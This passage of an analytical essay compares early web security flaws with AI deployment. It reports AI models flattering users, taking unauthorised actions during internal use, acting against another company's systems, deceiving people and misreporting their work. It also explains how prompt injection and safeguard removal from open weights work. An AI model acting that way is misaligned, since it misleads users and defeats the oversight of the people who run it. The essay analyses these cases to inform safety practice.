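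Java also fell well short of the kind of design Anderson had recommended. It had many security features, but no formal policy and no small, clearly defined core that specialists could verify. Its record shows that good intentions and clever protections were not enough to make it secure. It is much weaker evidence on whether a more rigorous design would have worked, or whether anyone could have finished one in time to compete with Netscape and Microsoft.

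Browser makers found applets easier to remove because JavaScript had taken over most of the work planned for Java, not because Java was better designed. If applets had become as common as scripts, Google would probably have found it very hard to block them in 2015, however many flaws they had. Nobody can separate the effect of Java's design from the effect of its declining popularity, because there are only two languages to compare and they differed so much in how many pages used them.

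## Iterative deployment of AI: the argument and the cases where fixes were quick

Sun's engineers planned for hostile applets but could not foresee every attack. OpenAI argues that developers also cannot predict everything an AI system will do, so they should release their systems in steps and learn from what happens.

### The argument

The fullest version is in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025. It has four steps:

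1. Progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, is continuous. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems. It now expects a series of steadily more useful ones.
2. Theory and laboratory tests cannot predict every problem before release.
3. Real use reveals some of what the tests missed. It also gives society time to adapt.
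4. Developers can use what they learn from one system to make the next one safer.

The argument depends heavily on continuous progress. If AGI arrived in a single jump, developers would learn little about it from their experience with weaker systems. But OpenAI concludes that if each system resembles the last, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) offers some evidence that a company learns from how people use its models. In June 2020 the company began letting outside developers use its models, including GPT-3, which writes text, through an interface to its own computers. It had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which organised groups spread misleading political material. It caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3, but for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical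 products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI had also limited the length of the texts GPT-3 could produce, because earlier propagandists had written long ones by hand. A pilot study then found that the limits made little difference to how often people broke the rules. With experience, OpenAI came to think that short texts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger.

The web's history is a reason to treat the hope behind early release as three separate claims, because any one of them can fail while the others hold. For example, users noticed the fault in JavaScript's `==`, but every browser still has it.

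| Claim | Does OpenAI state it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use brings faults to light | Yes, repeatedly | Faults that tests before release missed |
| Developers then fix those faults | Partly: it says that lessons from use guide later safety measures | The date when the unsafe behaviour stopped |
| Fixing them is cheap | No: readers have to infer it from the company's preference for learning at small scale | The cost to everyone affected, including harm before the fix |

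OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse when it had no clear policy on them. It had also filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it could have, because it thought of the model as an internal research project.

### Limits that OpenAI accepts

The 2025 statement is more cautious than its critics sometimes suggest. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which weakens the last step of the argument. OpenAI also expects that a model's risks may one day be unacceptable even given its benefits. OpenAI might then test the model in a controlled setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools the model helped make.

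Another limit concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. OpenAI says that a developer who plans to publish them should first consider how a malicious person could modify the model. (A later update cannot remove a fault from copies that people have already downloaded.)

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a stricter rule for the most dangerous capabilities. The company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

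OpenAI therefore defends early release only for systems whose faults people can tolerate while the company learns about them, but OpenAI itself decides which systems qualify.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019. It could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company feared misuse, so it let a few news outlets try a demonstration and released only a partial version at first. It published the rest months later. Critics called the fears exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

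In its 2025 statement, OpenAI largely agrees with those critics. It describes GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" and says such caution made sense only when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in planning the release of GPT-2 and rejected this account. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which Brundage called "100% consistent" with iterative deployment.

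Brundage had defended that policy himself, in the 2022 post that listed him first in its byline. He objected to the burden of proof that the new statement seemed to set, under which people with concerns are alarmists unless they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

Brundage has the stronger argument. OpenAI may be right in hindsight that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but it could not have been sure in February 2019. Waiting a few months inconvenienced researchers, but OpenAI was planning to publish the weights, which it could never have recalled if the release had been a mistake.

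Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another.

Nolan also noticed that staged deployment, in which a small group tries a model before the company offers it more widely, was missing from the statement. In 2022 OpenAI had said that it regularly started with a small group of users. In the 2025 statement, it presents restricted access mainly as an option for riskier future models.

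### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI downgraded persuasion as a risk in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher thought OpenAI could reasonably handle the problem through its terms of service, and added that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release.

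Nine days after that article, on 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, praised poor ideas and agreed with users' doubts. It could also feed their anger or encourage them to act on impulse. Users posted examples over the weekend, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

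OpenAI published an explanation on 2 May. Developers train a model partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to give more replies like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often like replies that agree with them, and the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

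An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a hopeless business plan. The main score gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering reply 6, so training on that score alone favours honesty. Users' ratings give the honest reply 3 points and the flattering reply 7. If the company averages the two scores, the flattering reply wins by 6.5 to 5.5, even if nobody intended that.

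OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for flattery, and it released the update because the evaluations and user trial were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision.

The fault became obvious within days because millions of people were using the model. But the testers' unease means it could have been found without a wide release, much as an outside review could have found Netscape's guessable keys. User feedback had also helped cause the fault. Feedback similarly helped cause a flaw in JavaScript in 1995, when Netscape employees trying out the language asked Eich to make "404" equal 404.

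OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards. It said that it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the other figures looked good;
- add tests for flattery;
- give more weight to the impressions of people who try a model by hand;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else;
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

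The repair was quick because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own computers. Netscape had to persuade millions of people to download a corrected browser, while OpenAI could change the model for everyone without asking them to do anything. The repair was also a patch in the strict sense, because hardly anyone had come to rely on the update after only a few days.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

People had much more time to get used to GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 the company introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu without a transition period.

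Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o's behavior, and others had come to think of it as a friend and found the new model cold. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again.

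OpenAI removed GPT-4o mainly to make the product simpler, and had not presented the removal as a safety measure. But in OpenAI's tests with questions intended to provoke flattery, the new model gave flattering replies less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%. Some of the warmth that users wanted back was therefore probably hard to separate from the flattery that OpenAI wanted to reduce.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this may still have been several hundred thousand people. Business customers could keep using the model in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

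Removing the model from ChatGPT's ordinary menu took about six months from the first attempt, compared with well over a decade for each old version of SSL. OpenAI ran every copy itself, so it could watch usage fall and choose the retirement date. But the case shows that people can come to depend on a model within 15 months, even if no other software relies on it.

### Harm before the fix

Restoring an older model does not undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged their son and that the company had rushed safety testing to release the model in May 2024. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

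The death came two weeks before the flattering update, so the parents' complaint concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o and could not have been resolved by withdrawing that update. In August 2025, 15 months after the model's release, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If the allegations are right, the harms of learning from use included one that no later correction could reverse.

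Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, had made a general version of this complaint in March 2025. He told Nolan that gradual release could expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers had dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do this.

That is too sweeping, since ordinary software companies have tested products on their customers since at least Netscape's first beta, but it fairly describes the contrast with medicines. A drug company normally tests a new drug on a few people, then on larger groups, and must convince a regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks before selling it. Volunteers in these trials know they are taking part in an experiment, whereas most people who opened ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 did not know the model had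 changed.

Drug regulators also accept part of OpenAI's argument. They keep collecting reports after approving a medicine because rare side effects may appear only after millions of people have taken it. The disagreement is over who has to prove what before wide release and who judges the proof, which was also Brundage's concern.

A full drug-style trial for every update could take years, delaying improvements and safety fixes. It would also push companies towards rare, large releases, although Trager thought that frequent, small ones suited iterative deployment best. But a short trial with informed volunteers would be much less of a burden, and OpenAI proposed something close to that after April 2025.

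### The pause during internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a much more limited release. The company had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some employees use it under monitoring. The model took actions that its users had not authorised, in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access.

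The existing tests were better suited to models that worked for shorter periods. OpenAI's controls also tended to check one action at a time, but a series of actions that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved. This supports Trager's point, because the new model differed from earlier ones in a way that made the old tests less informative.

OpenAI made four changes before it restored access:

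1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task. The monitor can stop the work and ask the user to look at it.
4. It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, by 20 July, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

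OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence that use reveals faults and that a company can act on them. But this was a staged release to employees rather than the public, so people who want companies to test models on a small, monitored group before public release could also cite it.

The repair also took more than reversing an update. OpenAI had to build a new monitoring system, and the first version was deliberately cautious, so engineers had to keep adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The model had also published some results that its user wanted kept inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other people had already used them in their own work, so that mistake could not be undone. The results were a harmless improvement to a training method, but the same could happen with private data.

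### Whether lessons carry over

In another incident in 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, acted without authorisation against the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI prepared to release its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, it said retrospective tests suggested that its production safeguards, the protections around models in public use, would have prevented the incident. It had since strengthened them and planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first.

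OpenAI also used the incident to design a new test, which checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. On its face, this is how iterative deployment is supposed to work, because a failure in one model led to a test that the next one passed.

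Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated the incident, was not reassured. In comments quoted by the AI newsletter Transformer, he said such a sudden fall in specific kinds of misbehaviour suggested OpenAI was playing "whack-a-mole", covering up particular problems and leaving the underlying tendency alone. Viega and McGraw made much the same complaint about software patches.

Some evidence for Greenblatt's view soon appeared. The UK's AI Security Institute built its own simulation of that summer's incidents, in which Astra again went far outside its task and deceived people. OpenAI and the institute tested different situations, so their results do not contradict each other, but they suggest the improvement was narrower than a fall from 48% to zero implies.

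### The cancelled release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

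OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was much better at staying within the task. The next version of the same model did worse, so a lesson from one system does not automatically carry over to its successor, and developers have to test for the fault in each new version.

The cancellation is also evidence that testing before release is useful, because OpenAI found these faults without exposing the public to them. Earlier use may still have helped, since the company had built at least one such test from a real incident.

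Stopping at this point was simple compared with removing GPT-4o. OpenAI lost a product launch and some of what it had spent on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it didn't need anyone else's agreement, and no customer's work depended on the model yet.

Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. He also warned that testing agents individually cannot always predict how they will behave in groups.

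Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted evidence that any improvement would hold beyond the tests that had revealed the problem. He also called for independent oversight, saying that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI's handling of another case that month gave his argument some support. Young (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* that the company had apologised for its response to AI breaches of Australian government systems.

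## Prompt injection, agent protocols and released model weights

OpenAI could undo the update that made its model flatter users in about a day because it had an earlier version to restore and ran every copy of the model itself. Some other AI faults are harder to correct. Restoring an older model doesn't fix prompt injection, because no developer has one that is immune to it. The tools that AI systems connect to belong to thousands of separate programmers, and a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the copies.

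### Instructions and data in one stream

In prompt injection, an AI system wrongly treats text in a document or web page as an instruction. For example, a recruiter might ask a system to score a job applicant's CV. The software joins the recruiter's instructions and the CV into one sequence of text, which the language model continues one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the applicant has hidden in the CV a sentence addressed to the model, the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

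Like prompt injection, cross-site scripting comes from mixing untrusted text with instructions, but browsers recognise instructions by particular characters, which a site can escape. A language model has no such characters to escape because any ordinary sentence can work as an instruction, which is also what makes the model useful.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, draws a similar contrast with another web flaw. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article on 8 December 2025. Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. If a programmer pastes a visitor's text into a command, the database may run part of that text as a command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never become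 a command.

A language model receives instructions and data in the same sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, but the marks are also tokens, and training only makes it likely that the model will follow them. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Outside developers had been building on GPT-3 for two years by then, so a limited release was enough to reveal the flaw. The companies that later gave AI systems access to email and web browsers could have known about it from the start.

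Specialists also expected such faults to be hard to patch. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reported the conclusions of a July 2022 workshop. They warned that removing a vulnerability from a model might require expensive retraining, or might not be feasible at all. Retraining could also make the model worse at its normal work. Developers would therefore be more likely to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and concentrate on limiting the harm.

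### Training, filters and limits on action

Developers have tried to detect injected instructions before the model reads them, to mark untrusted text more clearly, and to train models to put the user's instructions first. David C thinks all three can help, but is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more systematic effort. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI improves its defences in a loop:

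1. It trains a second model to attack the agent, rewarding it for attacks that work.
2. The attacking model tries each idea in a simulator, sees how the agent would reason and act, and revises the attack.
3. OpenAI retrains the agent on the successful attacks, giving priority to those it currently fails to resist.
4. It sends the new version to all Atlas users and uses what it has learned to improve the monitoring around the model.

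The attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in reports from outsiders, so the company could fix some weaknesses before anyone was known to have exploited them. OpenAI also has an advantage over real attackers because it can see reasoning that it hides from users.

But on 22 December 2025, two weeks after the NCSC's article, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. It hoped to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive.

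The other approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends ordinary software controls that restrict its actions regardless of what it has read. A simple rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to those of that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open the user's private files, because the stranger could not open them.

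This rule could protect people even from attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it makes agents much less convenient. People want an assistant that can read an invitation, check their calendar and send a reply. David C says the remaining risk is too high for some systems, which may not be good uses for language models.

OpenAI's Atlas asks users to confirm certain important steps, such as a purchase, and OpenAI advises them to check these requests carefully. But users may stop reading the requests, as Dean and colleagues feared would happen with Java.

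In Unmitigated Risk's *Talent Isn’t a Security Strategy*, a former engineer on Internet Explorer 3 and 4 compares the early web to a demonstration in which a calendar invitation caused Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in a user's home. The engineer recalls that Microsoft, in its race with Netscape, let web pages use Windows components it had never designed for untrusted sites. The main protection was a box asking the user to approve. The engineer thinks a diagram of where untrusted text could go would have revealed the danger before release.

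The same article calls prompt injection "the same shape of problem" as SQL injection, which programmers overcame by making the safe method the default. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages people to wait for an equivalent of the parameterised query. He is right about the model itself, but the former Microsoft engineer is right about the software around it. Companies can choose safe defaults for that software now, and they still leave many of them out.

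### How often attacks succeed

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with a report on how it had tested the model, the *System Card* (2026), which gives success rates for prompt injection in several settings. The extra safeguards in the table inspect incoming text for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also checked the model's actions. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

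| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attacks without extra safeguards | Successful attacks with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64%, in 10 of 110 | None |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26%, in 31 of 40 | 2.05%, in 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, in 38 of 40 | 12.80%, in 36 of 40 |

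The result for operating a computer is a large improvement on February 2026. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in such a setting then succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, compared with 2 out of 14 for Fable 5.1. The attacks may have changed, and the two models belong to different product lines, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

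The coding results show how a good security score can mislead. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. Gray Swan, which supplies the automated attacker, later trained a stronger version. The older attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%, so the low figure was largely due to the older attacker's weakness.

Anthropic considers the stronger attacker much more dangerous than a realistic opponent. Gray Swan trained this attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and allowed it 200 attempts at each. A criminal usually does not know exactly how the target is set up, and repeated failures may attract attention. The browser test has the opposite limitation because its attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The safeguards' complete success in that test is therefore weaker evidence of how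 they would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

In Fable 5.1's test against the stronger attacker, all the successful attacks were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to detect possible cybersecurity misuse and send those requests to Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in the test went there. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Browsers that fell back to SSL 3.0 had a similar problem, since in both cases a precaution taken for another reason exposed users to an older system's weaknesses. Fable 5.1's perfect score may overstate its resistance to attack, because the classifier had probably removed many of the more dangerous requests.

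Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of fixed attacks, which it developed with government institutes and AI companies. It chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions that had worked on several models, and uses them in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% against its predecessor, Fable 5. Among other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison, the lowest rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran without their special protection against prompt injection, so the lead is probably real, at least against known attacks.

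According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections that arrived in outside material, which means almost 3% worked. This result is not comparable with Anthropic's figures because the companies used different tests. In July, OpenAI had already acknowledged in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models scored too high on the commonly used tests for those tests to reveal much more. It had trained another automated attacker to look for the remaining weaknesses.

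People who attack models for prizes also still succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results from a public contest in the second half of November 2026, in which between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Gray Swan's contests mix prompt injections with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules, so these are not rates for prompt injection alone. But even at 0.3%, a persistent attacker would succeed about once in 330 attempts.

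Willison (2025) rejects the common reply that no security measure is perfect. A parameterised query protects a database completely against SQL injection if the programmer uses it correctly, and a programmer who makes a mistake can restore full protection by correcting it. If this defence worked only 99% of the time, Willison argues, no online service that relied on such a database would be safe.

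Scale makes this objection stronger. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on Fable 5.1 had a 0.1% chance of success. If an attacker sent a message with the same chance of success to a million people's assistants, about 1,000 would follow it. That may be acceptable if the worst an assistant can do is write a poor summary, but not if it can send out private documents.

Musser and colleagues were therefore right that developers would reduce the risk without removing the flaw. But they overestimated the difficulty of retraining, which OpenAI now does as routine maintenance. They wrote that attacks on AI models had so far occurred mostly in research settings. Companies have since connected these models to real mailboxes and files, so a successful attack can do more damage. Cross cites a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that could have leaked data without the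 user doing anything.

### The Model Context Protocol

Before 2024, programmers connecting AI systems to calendars, databases or company files usually wrote a separate connection for each combination of AI system and tool. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common set of rules that lets any compatible AI application use any compatible tool.

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "When am I free on Friday?" The assistant's software has already requested a list of available functions from a calendar server, a small program that uses the protocol. The model chooses the function that looks up appointments, and the software sends the request. The server returns the appointments as text, which is added to the model's input. The server needs to check whether the request comes from someone entitled to see that calendar.

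The first version of the protocol provided no standard way to check this. Anthropic wrote that authentication and authorization (establishing who is asking and what they may do) were not yet part of the core specification, and left programmers to arrange their own. This gap was less risky for the many early servers that ran on the user's own computer, where the assistant started them directly and no stranger could reach them over the internet. But the same version let programmers put servers on a network.

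Later revisions filled the gap:

| Revision | Main change to access control |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 (first version) | No standard method |
| 26 March 2025 | Added an optional method based on OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons |
| 18 June 2025 | Separated the tool server from the service that issues access passes, and required each pass to name the server it is for |
| 25 November 2025 | Gave applications a simpler way to identify themselves to servers they had not met before |

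Without the June change, a malicious server that received a user's access pass might have been able to use it to act as that user on another server.

Surveys from 2025 suggest that many programmers did not use these methods. In July the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their functions to anyone who asked. Some may have been meant for the public, and such scans find the most exposed servers, so the true share without access control was lower. In October another company, Astrix, examined about 5,200 servers whose code was public. About 88% needed credentials to reach the service behind them, but 53% relied on long-lived fixed keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. Both companies sell security products. Their figures are also at least a year old and date from the protocol's first year, so practice may have changed since.

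Anthropic corrected the specification after only four months by adding a standard method. OpenAI adopted the protocol at about the same time, so most of the servers now in use have probably appeared since. Eich had wanted a similar chance to correct JavaScript before other companies copied it. Programmers' complaints about the March version of MCP also helped shape the June version. On this evidence, early release worked fairly well for MCP.

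It is less clear that the correction came early enough for the servers themselves. Access control remained optional, so a server without it still complied with the rules. Old servers can also easily stay in use, because an application and a server begin by agreeing on a version they both support. Browsers and servers do much the same with SSL, which allowed SSL 2.0 to survive for decades despite its early replacement. MCP has one advantage because a few companies make the most popular AI applications. If they agreed to refuse unprotected servers, most server owners would have to adapt, as website owners did when Chrome changed its cookie default.

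Even perfect access control would not prevent prompt injection. A mail server can correctly verify a user's identity and then return a stranger's message, which enters the model's context along with everything else. Servers' descriptions of their own functions also enter the context, so installing a malicious tool lets its author write directly to the model.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anyone who has a model's weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without contacting its developer. The developer can remove the weights from its website or publish a better version, but it cannot change or delete copies that people have already downloaded, and it usually does not know who has them.

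Old browsers were hard to replace for a similar reason, but servers could eventually refuse their connections. A person can run a model on a private computer without anyone else's cooperation, and the file will work as well in 20 years as it does today.

Companies often fine-tune a published model (train it further for their own purposes), which makes flaws even harder to fix. Musser and colleagues warned that a fix for the original may not carry over to fine-tuned versions. The owners of those versions would have to learn of the flaw, repeat their training on the corrected model and check the result.

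The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1-0528 model in May 2025. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as the leading American models it tested. The US government wants American models to prevail, and the center's report was openly critical of Chinese ones. Other researchers can, however, download the same weights and repeat the test. DeepSeek has since released newer models, but these don't change the copies of R1-0528 that people already have.

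Users can also remove safeguards on purpose. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. It warned that attackers could retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests, and that it would then be unable to add protections or withdraw access. Within weeks, people were sharing altered versions that rarely refused anything. OpenAI had tested for this risk before release by retraining the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" threshold in its safety framework. The test was sensible because OpenAI could not reverse the release, but it could cover only the methods of misuse that OpenAI knew about in 2025.

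Open weights have considerable benefits for safety research. Researchers can examine a model's internals, test defences by retraining it and publish results that others can check. They can return to exactly the same model years later, whereas a company can change or remove a hosted model at any time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Open weights also protect people who rely on a model from its sudden withdrawal.

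A flaw in open weights can be hard to remove even after someone finds it. A programmer who reads source code can often point to the faulty line and suggest a fix. The numbers in a model are not labelled by what they do, so a researcher who finds a dangerous behaviour may be unable to say which of them to change. A fix, if someone finds one, protects only the people who install it, and those who want the dangerous behaviour can keep the old file.

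In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. That is a reasonable policy for models whose worst misuse is tolerable. But for a more dangerous model, the evidence that justified acting would come from weights people already had, so the government could restrict only later releases.

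## What the cases share, and how far the web is a guide to AI

Netscape fixed its guessable keys in ten days, but Chrome still accepts third-party cookies 30 years after engineers warned about them. The table lists the answers to the four questions for each web flaw.

| Flaw | Publicly known | Remedy available | Unsafe behaviour gone, or off by default | Who had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable keys | September 1995 | Ten days later | As users installed the new version | Netscape, its users and the owners of its servers |
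| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | 1996 | Two browsers in 2006, but 17% of web servers still accepted it in 2016 | Browser makers and server owners |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 for lesser faults, 2014 for POODLE | 1999 | Firefox and Chrome within months of POODLE | A few browser makers |
| Export-grade encryption | From the start | 2000, when US rules changed | Attackers could still exploit it in 2015 | Software makers and server owners |
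| Third-party cookies | February 1996 | February 1997 | Blocked in Safari in 2020, partitioned for all Firefox users in 2022, still on in Chrome | Browser makers |
| Java applets | 1996 | Patches from 1996, but no lasting repair | Chrome in 2015 | Browser makers and sites with applets |
| JavaScript's `==` | Late 1996 | December 1996, in a beta | Still there | Owners of pages that relied on it |
| Cross-site scripting | February 2000 at the latest | At once, page by page | Still common | Every site owner |
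| Cross-site request forgery | May 2000 | Early 2000s, form by form | Chrome in 2020, with exceptions | Every site owner, until Google changed the default |
| `typeof null` | 2008 or earlier | Proposed by 2011 | Still there | Programmers whose scripts relied on it |

Engineers usually had some remedy within a few years, and most of the delay came afterwards. A single owner could quickly fix code that nobody relied on, but fixes were slow when many parties relied on the faulty behaviour.

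This is partly true by definition, because a patch is a change that breaks nothing others rely on. But we need the dates to see how soon people come to rely on a fault. After 15 months, so many sites used Netscape's cookies that the IETF's engineers gave up on a new design. About 18 months after the first beta, it was too late for Eich to correct `==`.

Cross-site scripting does not fit the pattern well. No legitimate page depends on the flaw, so it can be fixed with a patch, but millions of owners have to patch their own pages. Repairs can therefore be slow because so many people have to make them, even when nobody relies on the flaw.

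Third-party cookies fit the pattern even less well. In 1997 two companies could have changed one setting, but they sided with their paying customers, and users lost privacy.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge (not the Anderson of the Air Force report), gave a good explanation for cases like this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When an American customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security. Anderson concluded that we should expect trouble when the party who can protect a system is not the one who suffers if it fails.

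Ten cases are too few for statistics, and many of them involve the same browsers and the same few years. They are more useful for identifying possible causes than for measuring how much each one matters.

### A simple cost model

If one company owns the faulty code, a patch costs roughly what the programming costs, however many people use the product. Call this *F*. The cost of a retirement is closer to

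*F* + *N* × *c* + *K*

where *N* is the number of dependents (the pages, servers or programs that rely on the behaviour), *c* is the average cost of changing each one, and *K* is the cost of coordination. Coordination includes warning people, reaching agreement with competitors and handling exceptions.

Suppose a browser has an unsafe feature that sites find useful. All the figures in this example are invented.

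| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (*F*) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
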